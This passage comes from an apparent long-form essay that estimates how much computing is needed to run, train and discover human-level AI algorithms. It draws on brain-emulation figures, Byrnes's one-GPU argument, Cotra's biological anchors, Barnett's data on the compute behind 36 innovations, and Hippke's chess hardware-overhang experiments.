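The brain's energy supply gives a much looser limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer on 20 watts could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^19 with current designs for multiplication circuits. A computer might need more than this to match the brain, because the brain may do something quite unlike FLOP and because computation can in theory avoid nearly all erasure, but Carlsmith thinks that unlikely.

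Some people think evolution must have brought the brain close to Landauer's limit, which would suggest a very large amount of computing. Byrnes replies that a brain spends much of its energy on things other than computing. An axon, for instance, uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike, which only moves a bit from one place to another.

Carlsmith's last method compares the brain's communication with that of computers. AI Impacts treated each spike through a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimated that the brain makes 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 such steps per second. Supercomputers that run a standard test of this ability have about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second. At that ratio, the brain would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Christiano instead judged that the brain's communication was no better than that of a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017 that does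 about 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate. The supercomputer ratio seems like especially weak evidence because it depends on what engineers chose to build.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Brain emulation requires much more computing. An emulation is a program that reproduces a brain's internal workings at some level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap with estimates for several levels of detail. AI Impacts lists them as 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for one that models the neurons' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that also includes the cells' chemistry.

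Across all levels of detail, the roadmap's figures run from 10^15 to 10^30. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found the hardware requirements still "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs. In the simpler of their two worked examples, neurons add up their inputs, leak charge and fire at a threshold. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. In both, they found that a single modern graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a fruit fly's brain, while a human brain would need a large cluster.

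A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, gives a figure of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the complex human model, 98% of it for synapses. That is 14,000 times Carlsmith's best guess. Much of the difference arises because an emulation of this kind typically updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. At Carlsmith's firing rates, each synapse would be updated 10,000 to 100,000 times per spike.

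An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the computing by several orders of magnitude, although the reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once. The forum post makes various other adjustments and arrives at 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Its author made many of the calculations with the AI model Claude.

Memory then becomes the main problem. The post estimates that the state of the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. But 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 H100s, so the lower H100 counts seem to require some compression. Event-driven updating doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the computer has to store the state of idle synapses too.

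The largest attempt so far fell far short of these calculations. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes this 2024 simulation at Fudan University, which used 14,000 graphics chips to model 86 billion neurons. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, even though the researchers gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as in a real brain. They also had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan. Schons estimates that even the simplest human-scale model would need 20,000 chips, which would spend most of their time moving data.

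Neither of the two examples from Zanichelli and colleagues includes long-term learning, so neither emulation could form new memories, and a complete one might need still more computing. But these figures apply to someone who has to copy the brain's parts because they don't know what the parts do. Someone who had discovered the brain's algorithm could leave out every detail the algorithm didn't need.

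### Byrnes's case for one graphics card

Byrnes thinks such an algorithm would need far less computing. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level machine at human speed. He gave 85% to the weaker claim that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at 20% of human speed or more. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a much higher standard than matching a capable person. His estimates are for running the machine, not training it, and they allow about three years for people to make the algorithm more efficient after it becomes widely known.

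He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes but takes the low end of most ranges. He thinks 10^14 is a much better estimate of the number of synapses than 10^15, and that 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1. He allows for 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and counts one FLOP for each. The upper end, 10^14 FLOP/s, is close to the card's speed of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

Byrnes considers this a very conservative upper bound, because it includes the computing needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles. It could get the same answer by simulating a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, but that would take vastly more computing. By analogy, he thinks programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithms could implement them directly with perhaps a hundredth of the computing. He admits he gives no justification for that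 number.

In 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce the console perfectly on a PC struggled to reach full speed with a 3-gigahertz processor, a thousand times faster than the original. But in the 1990s, people were already playing the same games on 25-megahertz PCs with less exact emulators, which had small errors and needed patches for some games.

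Giving up perfect accuracy reduced the computing the emulators needed by a factor of about 120, which is close to Byrnes's factor of 100. But that doesn't mean he can divide his own estimate by 100, because one FLOP per spike is already a very rough imitation of a synapse, more like the emulators of the 1990s than the perfect one. Even those emulators needed a processor about eight times as fast as the console's. The calculator is a better analogy, since whoever writes the direct program knows that the calculator is multiplying. It applies only if people come to understand the brain equally well, which they might if they discover the missing algorithm. Byrnes reaches 10^14 without the factor of 100, which he treats as a safety margin.

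Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of information. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take far more, 100 terabytes, which is thousands of times the card's 24 GB. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mostly holds the kind of knowledge found in language models, such as vocabulary and facts. The language model GPT-3 might compress to 100 GB, and he guessed that it contained 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person has. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 GB, and the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, he calculated that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB.

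So the brain uses about 1,000 synapses for each bit. Byrnes suggests that it needs this many because a synapse both stores information and calculates with it. If a thousand calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it, whereas a computer can store it once and look it up each time. For example, the part of the cortex that first processes images seems to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field. An artificial network can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

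The card can read 1,000 GB per second from its memory, so it could go through 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second. Byrnes thought this was very likely enough for thinking at human speed. He also doubted that a thought uses everything a person knows. People often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests that most memories stay inactive until another thought leads to them.

### Objections about sparse arithmetic and compressed memory

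Jacob Cannell, who has written his own forecasts of AI from brain comparisons, objected in the discussion under Byrnes's post. He accepted the estimate of 10^14 spikes through synapses per second but denied that a graphics card could handle them at its rated speed. Graphics cards reach their highest speeds when they multiply dense matrices, which have few zeros, but most pairs of neurons in the brain aren't connected. Cannell calculated that a dense matrix would need at least 10^15 entries, most of them zero, to represent 10^14 synapses. Running through it 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 cards.

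That figure is avoidable. The 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s that Byrnes quotes is the speed of the card's general-purpose units, and a program for those units can skip the zeros. But Cannell's other objection would still apply. A card running a single mind can't use each weight it reads for many users at once, as it can with a language model, so it would have to fetch about one byte for every FLOP. At 10^14 FLOP/s, that means 10^14 bytes per second, and one card's memory delivers 10^12. By this calculation, a copy needs 100 cards.

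Even 100 cards would hold only 2.4 terabytes, or about a fifth of a bit per synapse. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take about 4,200 cards, or 1,250 H100s. A computer engineer in the same discussion made a similar calculation, got 68 terabytes, and concluded that memory would be a much greater problem than arithmetic.

Byrnes answers both by arguing that a program doesn't need to store the synapses separately, because the information in them would fit in a much smaller space. Cannell thinks this would require more computation, because programs that compress information heavily usually have to do more work to use it. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but a computer must then use all of the network's parameters to work out what is at a single point. If the scene is stored in a large table instead, the computer can look up the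 point in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain is like the table, with many synapses but only a few in use at a time.

If so, compressing the brain's knowledge into 10 GB would greatly increase the arithmetic. Byrnes tested this against GPT-3. He assumed that the brain's language and concept areas do a tenth of its 10^14 FLOP/s and that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. That makes 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. He guessed that GPT-3 needed about a tenth as much, 3 × 10^11 FLOP, to process one token and learn from it. GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly, so compression didn't seem to have made thinking take more computation.

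The comparison between GPT-3 and the brain is too rough to settle the matter. Cannell estimated that GPT-3 used about 8 × 10^11 FLOP and thought that the brain might use as little as 3 × 10^11, so either could use more. The comparison also treats one token as roughly equal to one human thought, which is hard to check. Another reader pointed out that Byrnes's memory estimate assumed an answer to the hardest part of the question, which was whether language models already stored enough for human-level language ability.

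Byrnes counters estimates of tens of terabytes with the good point that artificial networks already recognise speech, control robots and write text with a hundred to a hundred thousand times less memory. This shows that copying every synapse is a wasteful way to get many of the abilities synapses provide, though it doesn't prove that a complete mind would fit in 10 GB.

### What the larger memory estimate does to the claim

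In June 2024 Byrnes corrected the post, raising his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculated that the text alone might take up 3 GB after compression, and perhaps much more if Peek had also remembered details like the look of the page.

He also admitted that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. That could take much more capacity than storing the knowledge it ends up with.

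Byrnes kept his 75% and 85% estimates anyway, explaining in a footnote that the change from 10 GB to 100 GB made little difference because he had already left room for error. As for the extra capacity, he guessed that tracking unlikely explanations matters for less than 1% of the brain's spikes. The rest of the time, a program could use a much smaller store that held only its main beliefs. He also expected future researchers to find ways around any shortage of memory bandwidth.

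The footnote doesn't explain where the 100 GB would be stored. The RTX 4090 can't hold it alone because it has 24 GB of memory, and the original post assumed only "a typical 16 GB chip". Five RTX 4090s or two H100s could hold it. But Byrnes's claim is about a whole PC, and a high-end PC can have 128 GB of ordinary memory in addition to the card's. The card would have to fetch the other 76 GB over a link that carries about 32 GB per second.

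Fetching all the data outside the card would take about 2.4 seconds, while Byrnes allows 0.3 seconds for a thought. If each thought needed all of that data, the system would run at about an eighth of human speed, too slow even for his weaker claim. The link can deliver about 10 GB in 0.3 seconds, so the PC could keep up if each thought needed no more than an eighth of the data outside the card. If the algorithm had to read from that memory 100 times a second, it could fetch only about 0.3 GB each time.

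The claim could therefore still be true, but with 100 GB on one PC, it now depends on most memories being dormant most of the time. In the original post, that was only an extra reason not to worry about bandwidth. Such dormancy is plausible, and because 100 GB is an upper limit, the brain may store much less. But the compressed knowledge must also take little computing to use, and learning must need little extra room. Byrnes supports both mainly with guesses. A probability of 75% seems too high for all of this to hold on a single PC. The same doubts matter much less for a server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB of fast memory.

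Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss a principle that saves the brain several orders of magnitude of computing, and will make up for it with more hardware. The first human-level algorithm could then need a large cluster even if he is right about the brain.

### From a 1982 chip to 10^17 FLOP/s

Some people think that much less computing power than a graphics card's would be enough. Byrnes quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Yudkowsky would not be surprised if the least powerful machine that human programmers could use were a home computer from 1995, though he thought they might take a hundred or a thousand years to get close to that limit. Byrnes could find no written argument for either claim.

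A 286 may be too slow to see. Even a modest video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second has about 9 million pixels per second, and a 286 could carry out only a few million instructions per second. This objection isn't decisive, since blind people do every kind of intellectual work. Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address at most 16 MB, about as much as the uncompressed text of 16 long books. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated to understand with so little stored knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to work out the missing facts as needed.

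A home computer from 1995 typically had no more memory than that, plus a hard disk that might hold 1 GB. It could do about 10^8 simple operations per second, one ten-millionth of Carlsmith's best guess. Nobody has proved that this is too little. But Yudkowsky was talking about where centuries of improvement might end, so his remark gives little reason to expect that an algorithm discovered tomorrow would run on such a machine.

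Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a much higher estimate. In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (2019), the physicist Anthony Aguirre asked them how much computing power a machine would need to match human mental ability at a comparable speed. The machine could be a brain emulation, an AI that passed a strong version of the Turing test, or a system that matched people in another specified way. In January 2023, when Byrnes wrote his post, the median estimate from 108 forecasters was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

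The median had fallen to 1.6 × 10^17 by October 2024 and 1.1 × 10^17 by February 2025. By autumn 2025, it was 9.9 × 10^16, with 127 forecasters answering the same question under a new title, Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability…* (2019). The forecasters disagree widely. In February 2025, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 3.6 × 10^14 to 3.1 × 10^19, a factor of almost 100,000.

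Byrnes thought the 2023 median was at least 3,000 times too high. He suspected that forecasters were assuming larger versions of existing models and no important new algorithms. He also recognized that they might be answering a different question. The Metaculus question is about the system five years after people first build one, and a very large language model might meet its standard without working like a brain or being as good a scientist as von Neumann. Both estimates could then be right, because the forecasters would be predicting how much computing the first successful systems will use, while Byrnes was estimating the least that would be enough.

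Serious estimates of the computing needed for an algorithm like the brain's mostly fall between one graphics card and a few thousand chips. The much larger figures are for copying the brain's parts in detail. In the table, an H100 counts as 10^15 FLOP/s unless the entry gives another basis for its chip count.

| Estimate | What it counts | FLOP/s | Hardware that would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The best program that people might ever write | about 10^8 | A home computer from 1995 |
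| Moravec, 1998 | Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up to the brain | about 10^14 (calculations per second) | About one RTX 4090 |
| Byrnes | The brain's algorithm, at one FLOP per spike through a synapse | 10^14 | About one RTX 4090, or five to hold 100 GB |
| Carlsmith, best guess | Enough to do the brain's cognitive tasks | 10^15 | One H100, if it has enough memory |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | The same, with more detailed neurons and synapses | 10^17 | 100 H100s |
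| Metaculus, autumn 2025 | Human-level systems five years after the first | 10^17 | 100 H100s |
| One byte per synapse | Memory for 10^14 separate synapses | 10^14 or more | 1,250 H100s, for their memory |
| Emulation, event-driven | Detailed neurons, with synapses updated when spikes arrive | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, for their memory |
| Emulation, fixed time steps | The same, with every synapse updated each 0.1 milliseconds | 1.4 × 10^19 | 200,000 H100s, at their slower speed for general arithmetic |
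| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | The electrical behaviour of the neurons | 10^22 | At least 10 million H100s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | The chemistry of the cells as well | 10^25 | At least 10 billion H100s |

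## How much computing does it take to find and train such an algorithm?

The estimates in that table are for running a finished system. A person spends about two decades learning before doing skilled work, and a machine that used the brain's algorithm would presumably have to learn too. Finding the algorithm would probably also take computing, because AI researchers find most of their algorithms by running experiments.

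### From one childhood to all of evolution

The simplest guess at the training compute is the amount of computing a brain does while it grows up. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, started from 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. She multiplied it by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, her rough figure for how long an intelligent person takes to reach peak productivity:

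10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A thousand H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could do about 10^24 operations in 29 days. The largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 500 times as much computing. In a mid-2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI estimates that run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers seldom publish these numbers, so a larger run may well have taken place already.

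If the missing algorithm learned as efficiently as a person, plenty of companies could afford to train it, but they might still have to wait. To get through 32 years of learning in 29 days, a system must take in experience 400 times as fast as a child does. It can do that with recorded text and video but not with experiments in the physical world, though many copies could experiment at once if the algorithm could pool what they learned.

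The lifetime figure also assumes that the programmers start with something as good as a newborn's brain. At the other extreme, Cotra counted the computing that produced the newborn, meaning everything that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

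10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

This total is 200 trillion times the computing used to train Grok 4. Larger brains hardly change it. By the same method, the brains of everyone alive in 2020 together performed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than those of the worms. The total excludes the computing needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, because Cotra assumed that developers would already have suitable training environments.

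Evolution was probably a wasteful way to search. Cotra points out that animal populations were as large as their habitats could support, regardless of what an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of a brain because it depends so much on luck. Her example is AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, less than evolution used in one second. If engineers needed as much computing as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

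Most of the 10^41 is also computing used to find the brain's design, which someone who already has the algorithm wouldn't need to repeat. They would need it only if the algorithm were itself a method of searching for minds, as evolution is.

### The 2020 forecast from biological anchors

Cotra used these two totals as "anchors", natural starting points for a guess. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020, then projected how soon better methods, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make it affordable.

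She multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that AI systems needed far more experience than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000. Another was that babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which a machine would have to get some other way. She also cited a brief comparison by Christiano, who found that human products typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

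For four more anchors, she started from the brain's speed and asked how much practice a network of that size would need. She assumed a model that does 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a person would handle the same amount of data. In existing neural networks, the number of training examples needed grows with the number of parameters. How long each example lasts depends on the task. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right, but a model that plans a research project may not find out for months. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon, and it was her biggest source of uncertainty. Her middle case works out roughly as follows, with examples that last about eight hours:

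10^16 FLOP per second × 3 × 10^4 seconds per example × 10^14 examples = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

The medians in the table combine Cotra's figures with those in Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report. Each weight is the probability she gives to that anchor being the right one.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning somewhat less efficient than a person's | 10^28 | 5% |
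| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but examples lasting years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of up to 32 years | 10^37 to 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | A search as inefficient as natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |

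She kept the last 10% for the possibility that even evolution's total would be too little.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor so little weight partly because of an argument about markets. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train. She reasoned that if ten or a hundred times as much computing were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and discounted everything up to 10^27. The absence of such a model is good evidence about the methods companies knew in 2020, but much weaker evidence about an algorithm nobody had found, since no company could have used it.

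Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, that chip prices per FLOP would halve about every two and a half years, and that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on a training run. The result was a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable to train by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a change of method that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could have worked out what it took to build the aeroplanes of 1920 by extrapolating from the machines of 1900. He also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, thought the elaborate model added little to its assumption that computing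 would keep getting cheaper. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way to set limits on the date.

Six years later, the 2052 median looks much too late, mostly because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews the forecast using a comparison by John Crox. Cotra expected effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient.

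Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers would have no simple benchmark to aim at. Nostalgebraist had pointed out this weakness at the time, almost in passing.

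With the corrected rates, a later version of the model by Tom Davidson gives 2030. A rough calculation from Cotra's table gives about the same year. Grok 4, released in 2025, was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Methods had improved threefold a year since 2020, so the same training would have taken about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. The medium-horizon anchor is about 250,000 times higher. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers would reach it in a little over five years.

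Recent forecasts give similar dates, though for narrower events. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt puts the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. None of these dates can be compared directly with 2052. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple the median for people who expect it within a few years.

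So far, the improvement has come from using more chips and steadily better training with existing methods, and Yudkowsky's change of method hasn't happened. His objection still matters because Cotra's projections leave out newly discovered algorithms. Her middle anchors apply to networks that need as much training as those of 2020, and a new algorithm might need far less.

### The ratio of training to running

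People need very little practice by the standards of AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as a year of that engineer's work. The ratio matches the number of years because the brain runs at much the same rate whether it is learning or working. For AI, he quotes Karnofsky's estimate that training would take "several hundred million" times as much computing as running the system for a year, a ratio about ten million times larger.

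A language model takes about three times as much arithmetic to learn from a token as to read one, because training runs the model and then works backwards through it to adjust the parameters. The ratio of training computation to a year's running computation therefore depends almost entirely on how much text the model learns from. GPT-3's text amounts to 100 lifetimes of reading, at 32 years each, so its training took roughly 10,000 times as much computing as running it for a year at human reading speed. That ratio is 500 times the human one, but far below several hundred million.

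The rest comes from extrapolation. At 10^16 FLOP/s, running for a year takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Cotra's short-horizon anchor of 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP is 30 million to 300 million times that. A ratio like Karnofsky's therefore follows if a network the size of the brain needs as much data as the trend in smaller networks implies, but nobody has tested this by training one.

Byrnes mostly responds to the puzzle by saying that different algorithms are different. He also mentions Carl Shulman's explanation that people die before they can finish learning. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute when it learns from about 20 tokens per parameter, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, a person reading three tokens a second would need about 20 million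 years to read that much text per parameter. On this view, evolution produced a very large brain that is undertrained because human lives are too short.

Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He thinks the brain's memory is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests, that people's skills level off in a way that doesn't fit this explanation well, and that there is no particular reason to expect a rule measured on language models to hold for the cortex. A smaller memory would shorten the reading time, but if the brain stores 100 GB, his upper limit, and each byte counts as a parameter, the reading would still take about 20,000 years, or a thousand childhoods.

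Cotra's point about what babies are born with provides another explanation. Evolution may have done much of the training in advance, in which case a childhood would take little computing, like the last few days of a long training run. A baby can inherit only so much, since the human genome holds only about 750 MB and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. But even a small amount of information can take a lot of computing to find. Byrnes expects a small team to find the necessary settings by trial and error. If he is wrong, the 20-fold ratio describes a stage of the work that programmers can reach only after a much longer search.

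The ratio determines who could use a discovery. If Byrnes is right that 10^14 FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level machine, training it at the human ratio would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 240 gaming PCs could do in a month if they could share the work perfectly. At 300 million to one, training would take about 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times the training compute of Grok 4, so nobody could train the machine even though anybody could run it. Byrnes doubts that such a large training requirement would let a few groups keep these systems to themselves for long. He expects somebody to leak the trained weights eventually, and adapting a trained model takes far less computing than making one.

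### The experiments behind 36 discoveries

Researchers can't tell whether a learning algorithm works until they have trained something with it. If every candidate needed a human lifetime of training, a company with the computing that produced Grok 4 could test 500 candidates. In practice, researchers try ideas on small models first and scale up the ones that work, so the computing needed for a discovery depends on how small a model they can use and still see that the idea is good.

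In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing went into developing 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training. Each was used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and some were inherited from earlier versions of those models. For each innovation, he added up the estimated FLOP spent on every model trained in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded the total speed of the hardware. Where a paper lacked these details, he sometimes got them from the researchers.

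Finding and training such an algorithm often takes very little computing. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the experiments that removed parts one at a time to see which mattered. Its inventors trained every model on a single machine with eight graphics chips. One H100 chip could repeat all of it in about a day.

Nine of the 36 took almost no computing in total. Many of these do the same mathematics faster or more compactly, so checking that the result is unchanged doesn't require training a full model. Some still need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing the data structures used in training a model among many chips, took a negligible number of operations, but its developers tested it on hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

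New innovations have been taking more computing to develop. Excluding those that used a negligible amount, Barnett found that the FLOP used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't fully explain the growth. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. By coincidence, 10^24 FLOP is also Cotra's figure for a human lifetime.

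Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a legal limit on computing. About half would have been possible if no project could have used more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100s per project gives about the same result. He thinks these figures exaggerate the effect of a limit, because researchers with less computing would have run more efficient experiments or let them run for longer. On this evidence, a university group or a small company could have found many of the ideas inside today's best open models. Byrnes expects the same of a new kind of algorithm, since people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on huge ones.

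Several omissions, however, bias Barnett's estimates downward. Published papers seldom mention failed experiments, and Barnett counts only the paper that introduced each idea, leaving out the work it built on and the later tests that showed it still helped in large models. The Transformer's 4 × 10^19 FLOP, for example, don't include other researchers' years of earlier work on attention, its central mechanism. The estimates also leave out the leading closed laboratories, which can afford the largest experiments. Barnett counts every innovation equally, whether it changed the field or saved a few per cent of the memory, so half of the innovations could represent much more or much less than half of the progress.

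A more basic problem is that Barnett's list can only include innovations that someone had enough compute to find. Suppose a hundred excellent algorithms look worse than the Transformer until they are trained with 10^28 FLOP, which is 20 times the compute of the largest known training run. Researchers would have tried some of them on small models, seen poor results and moved on, and the list would be the same. Some improvements are known to grow with scale, so researchers have probably dismissed some good ideas because they tested them on models that were too small. The 36 successes show that good ideas can be found with little compute, but they can't be used to estimate how many undiscovered ones require a lot of it, or whether the algorithm for human-level intelligence is among them.

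## How well do modern algorithms run on old computers?

Researchers can't test an algorithm that nobody has found yet, but they can run a later program at the speed of an older machine. If the program does the job, the older machine was fast enough and lacked only the program. Chess suits this test well because people have rated chess programs against each other since the 1980s.

### Stockfish at the speed of a 1994 desktop

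In May 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed only for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke worked out how fast a computer would have to be for Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, to play as well as Kasparov.

Stockfish chooses a move by examining the positions, called nodes, that possible moves and replies lead to. A slower computer examines fewer nodes in the same time, so Hippke could imitate old hardware on a new machine by limiting the nodes. He simulated 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8 played slower versions of itself and several older programs. He then used old benchmarks to convert nodes into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and to find roughly when desktop processors reached each speed.

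The Elo system turns results into ratings. A player whose rating is d points above the opponent's should, on average, score this share of the points:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score 76%, and one with a 400-point lead 91%. Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 at the speed of a 2019 computer, about 10^5 MIPS. Its rating dropped to Kasparov's 2850 at 68 MIPS, about 1,500 times slower. A 100-megahertz 486, a desktop processor that Intel introduced in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. With the right program, a home computer could have matched Kasparov that year, three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue beat him.

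Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of computing. He uses "overhang" to mean how much less computing the later program needs, not how many copies anyone could run. The overhang shrinks on even slower machines, such as the 386 computers of the 1980s. Hippke says this is because a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm.

Hippke also tried Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network trained by playing against itself. Leela is less suited to slow hardware, especially without a graphics chip. On a 200-megahertz Pentium it would have a rating of about 3000, but Stockfish 8 reaches that with about half the computing. Some of Leela's larger networks might not run on an old machine. Hippke infers from this that if human-level AI depends on some new kind of chip, nobody will be able to use the huge stock of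 older computers for it, and the overhang will be smaller until factories have made more of the new chips.

The experiment didn't use a 486. Hippke gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory throughout, while a typical 486 computer had a few megabytes. This difference probably matters less than it seems, since Stockfish uses most of the memory to store positions it has already examined, and changing the size of that store usually moves the rating by only a few points. But Hippke took that estimate of the effect on the rating from other people's tests and didn't vary the memory himself. The conversion to MIPS is also rough. In benchmarks of Stockfish 9, a processor from 2017 examines about 47 nodes a second for each MIPS, while a 150-megahertz Pentium examines only about 20. Counting MIPS therefore makes old processors look about twice as fast at running Stockfish as they are.

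*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the experiment using the number of nodes that old processors had actually searched per second. Hippke started from a known rating of 3302 at 17.5 million nodes per move, then repeatedly halved the number of nodes and played the versions before and after each halving against each other.

| Nodes per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
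|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

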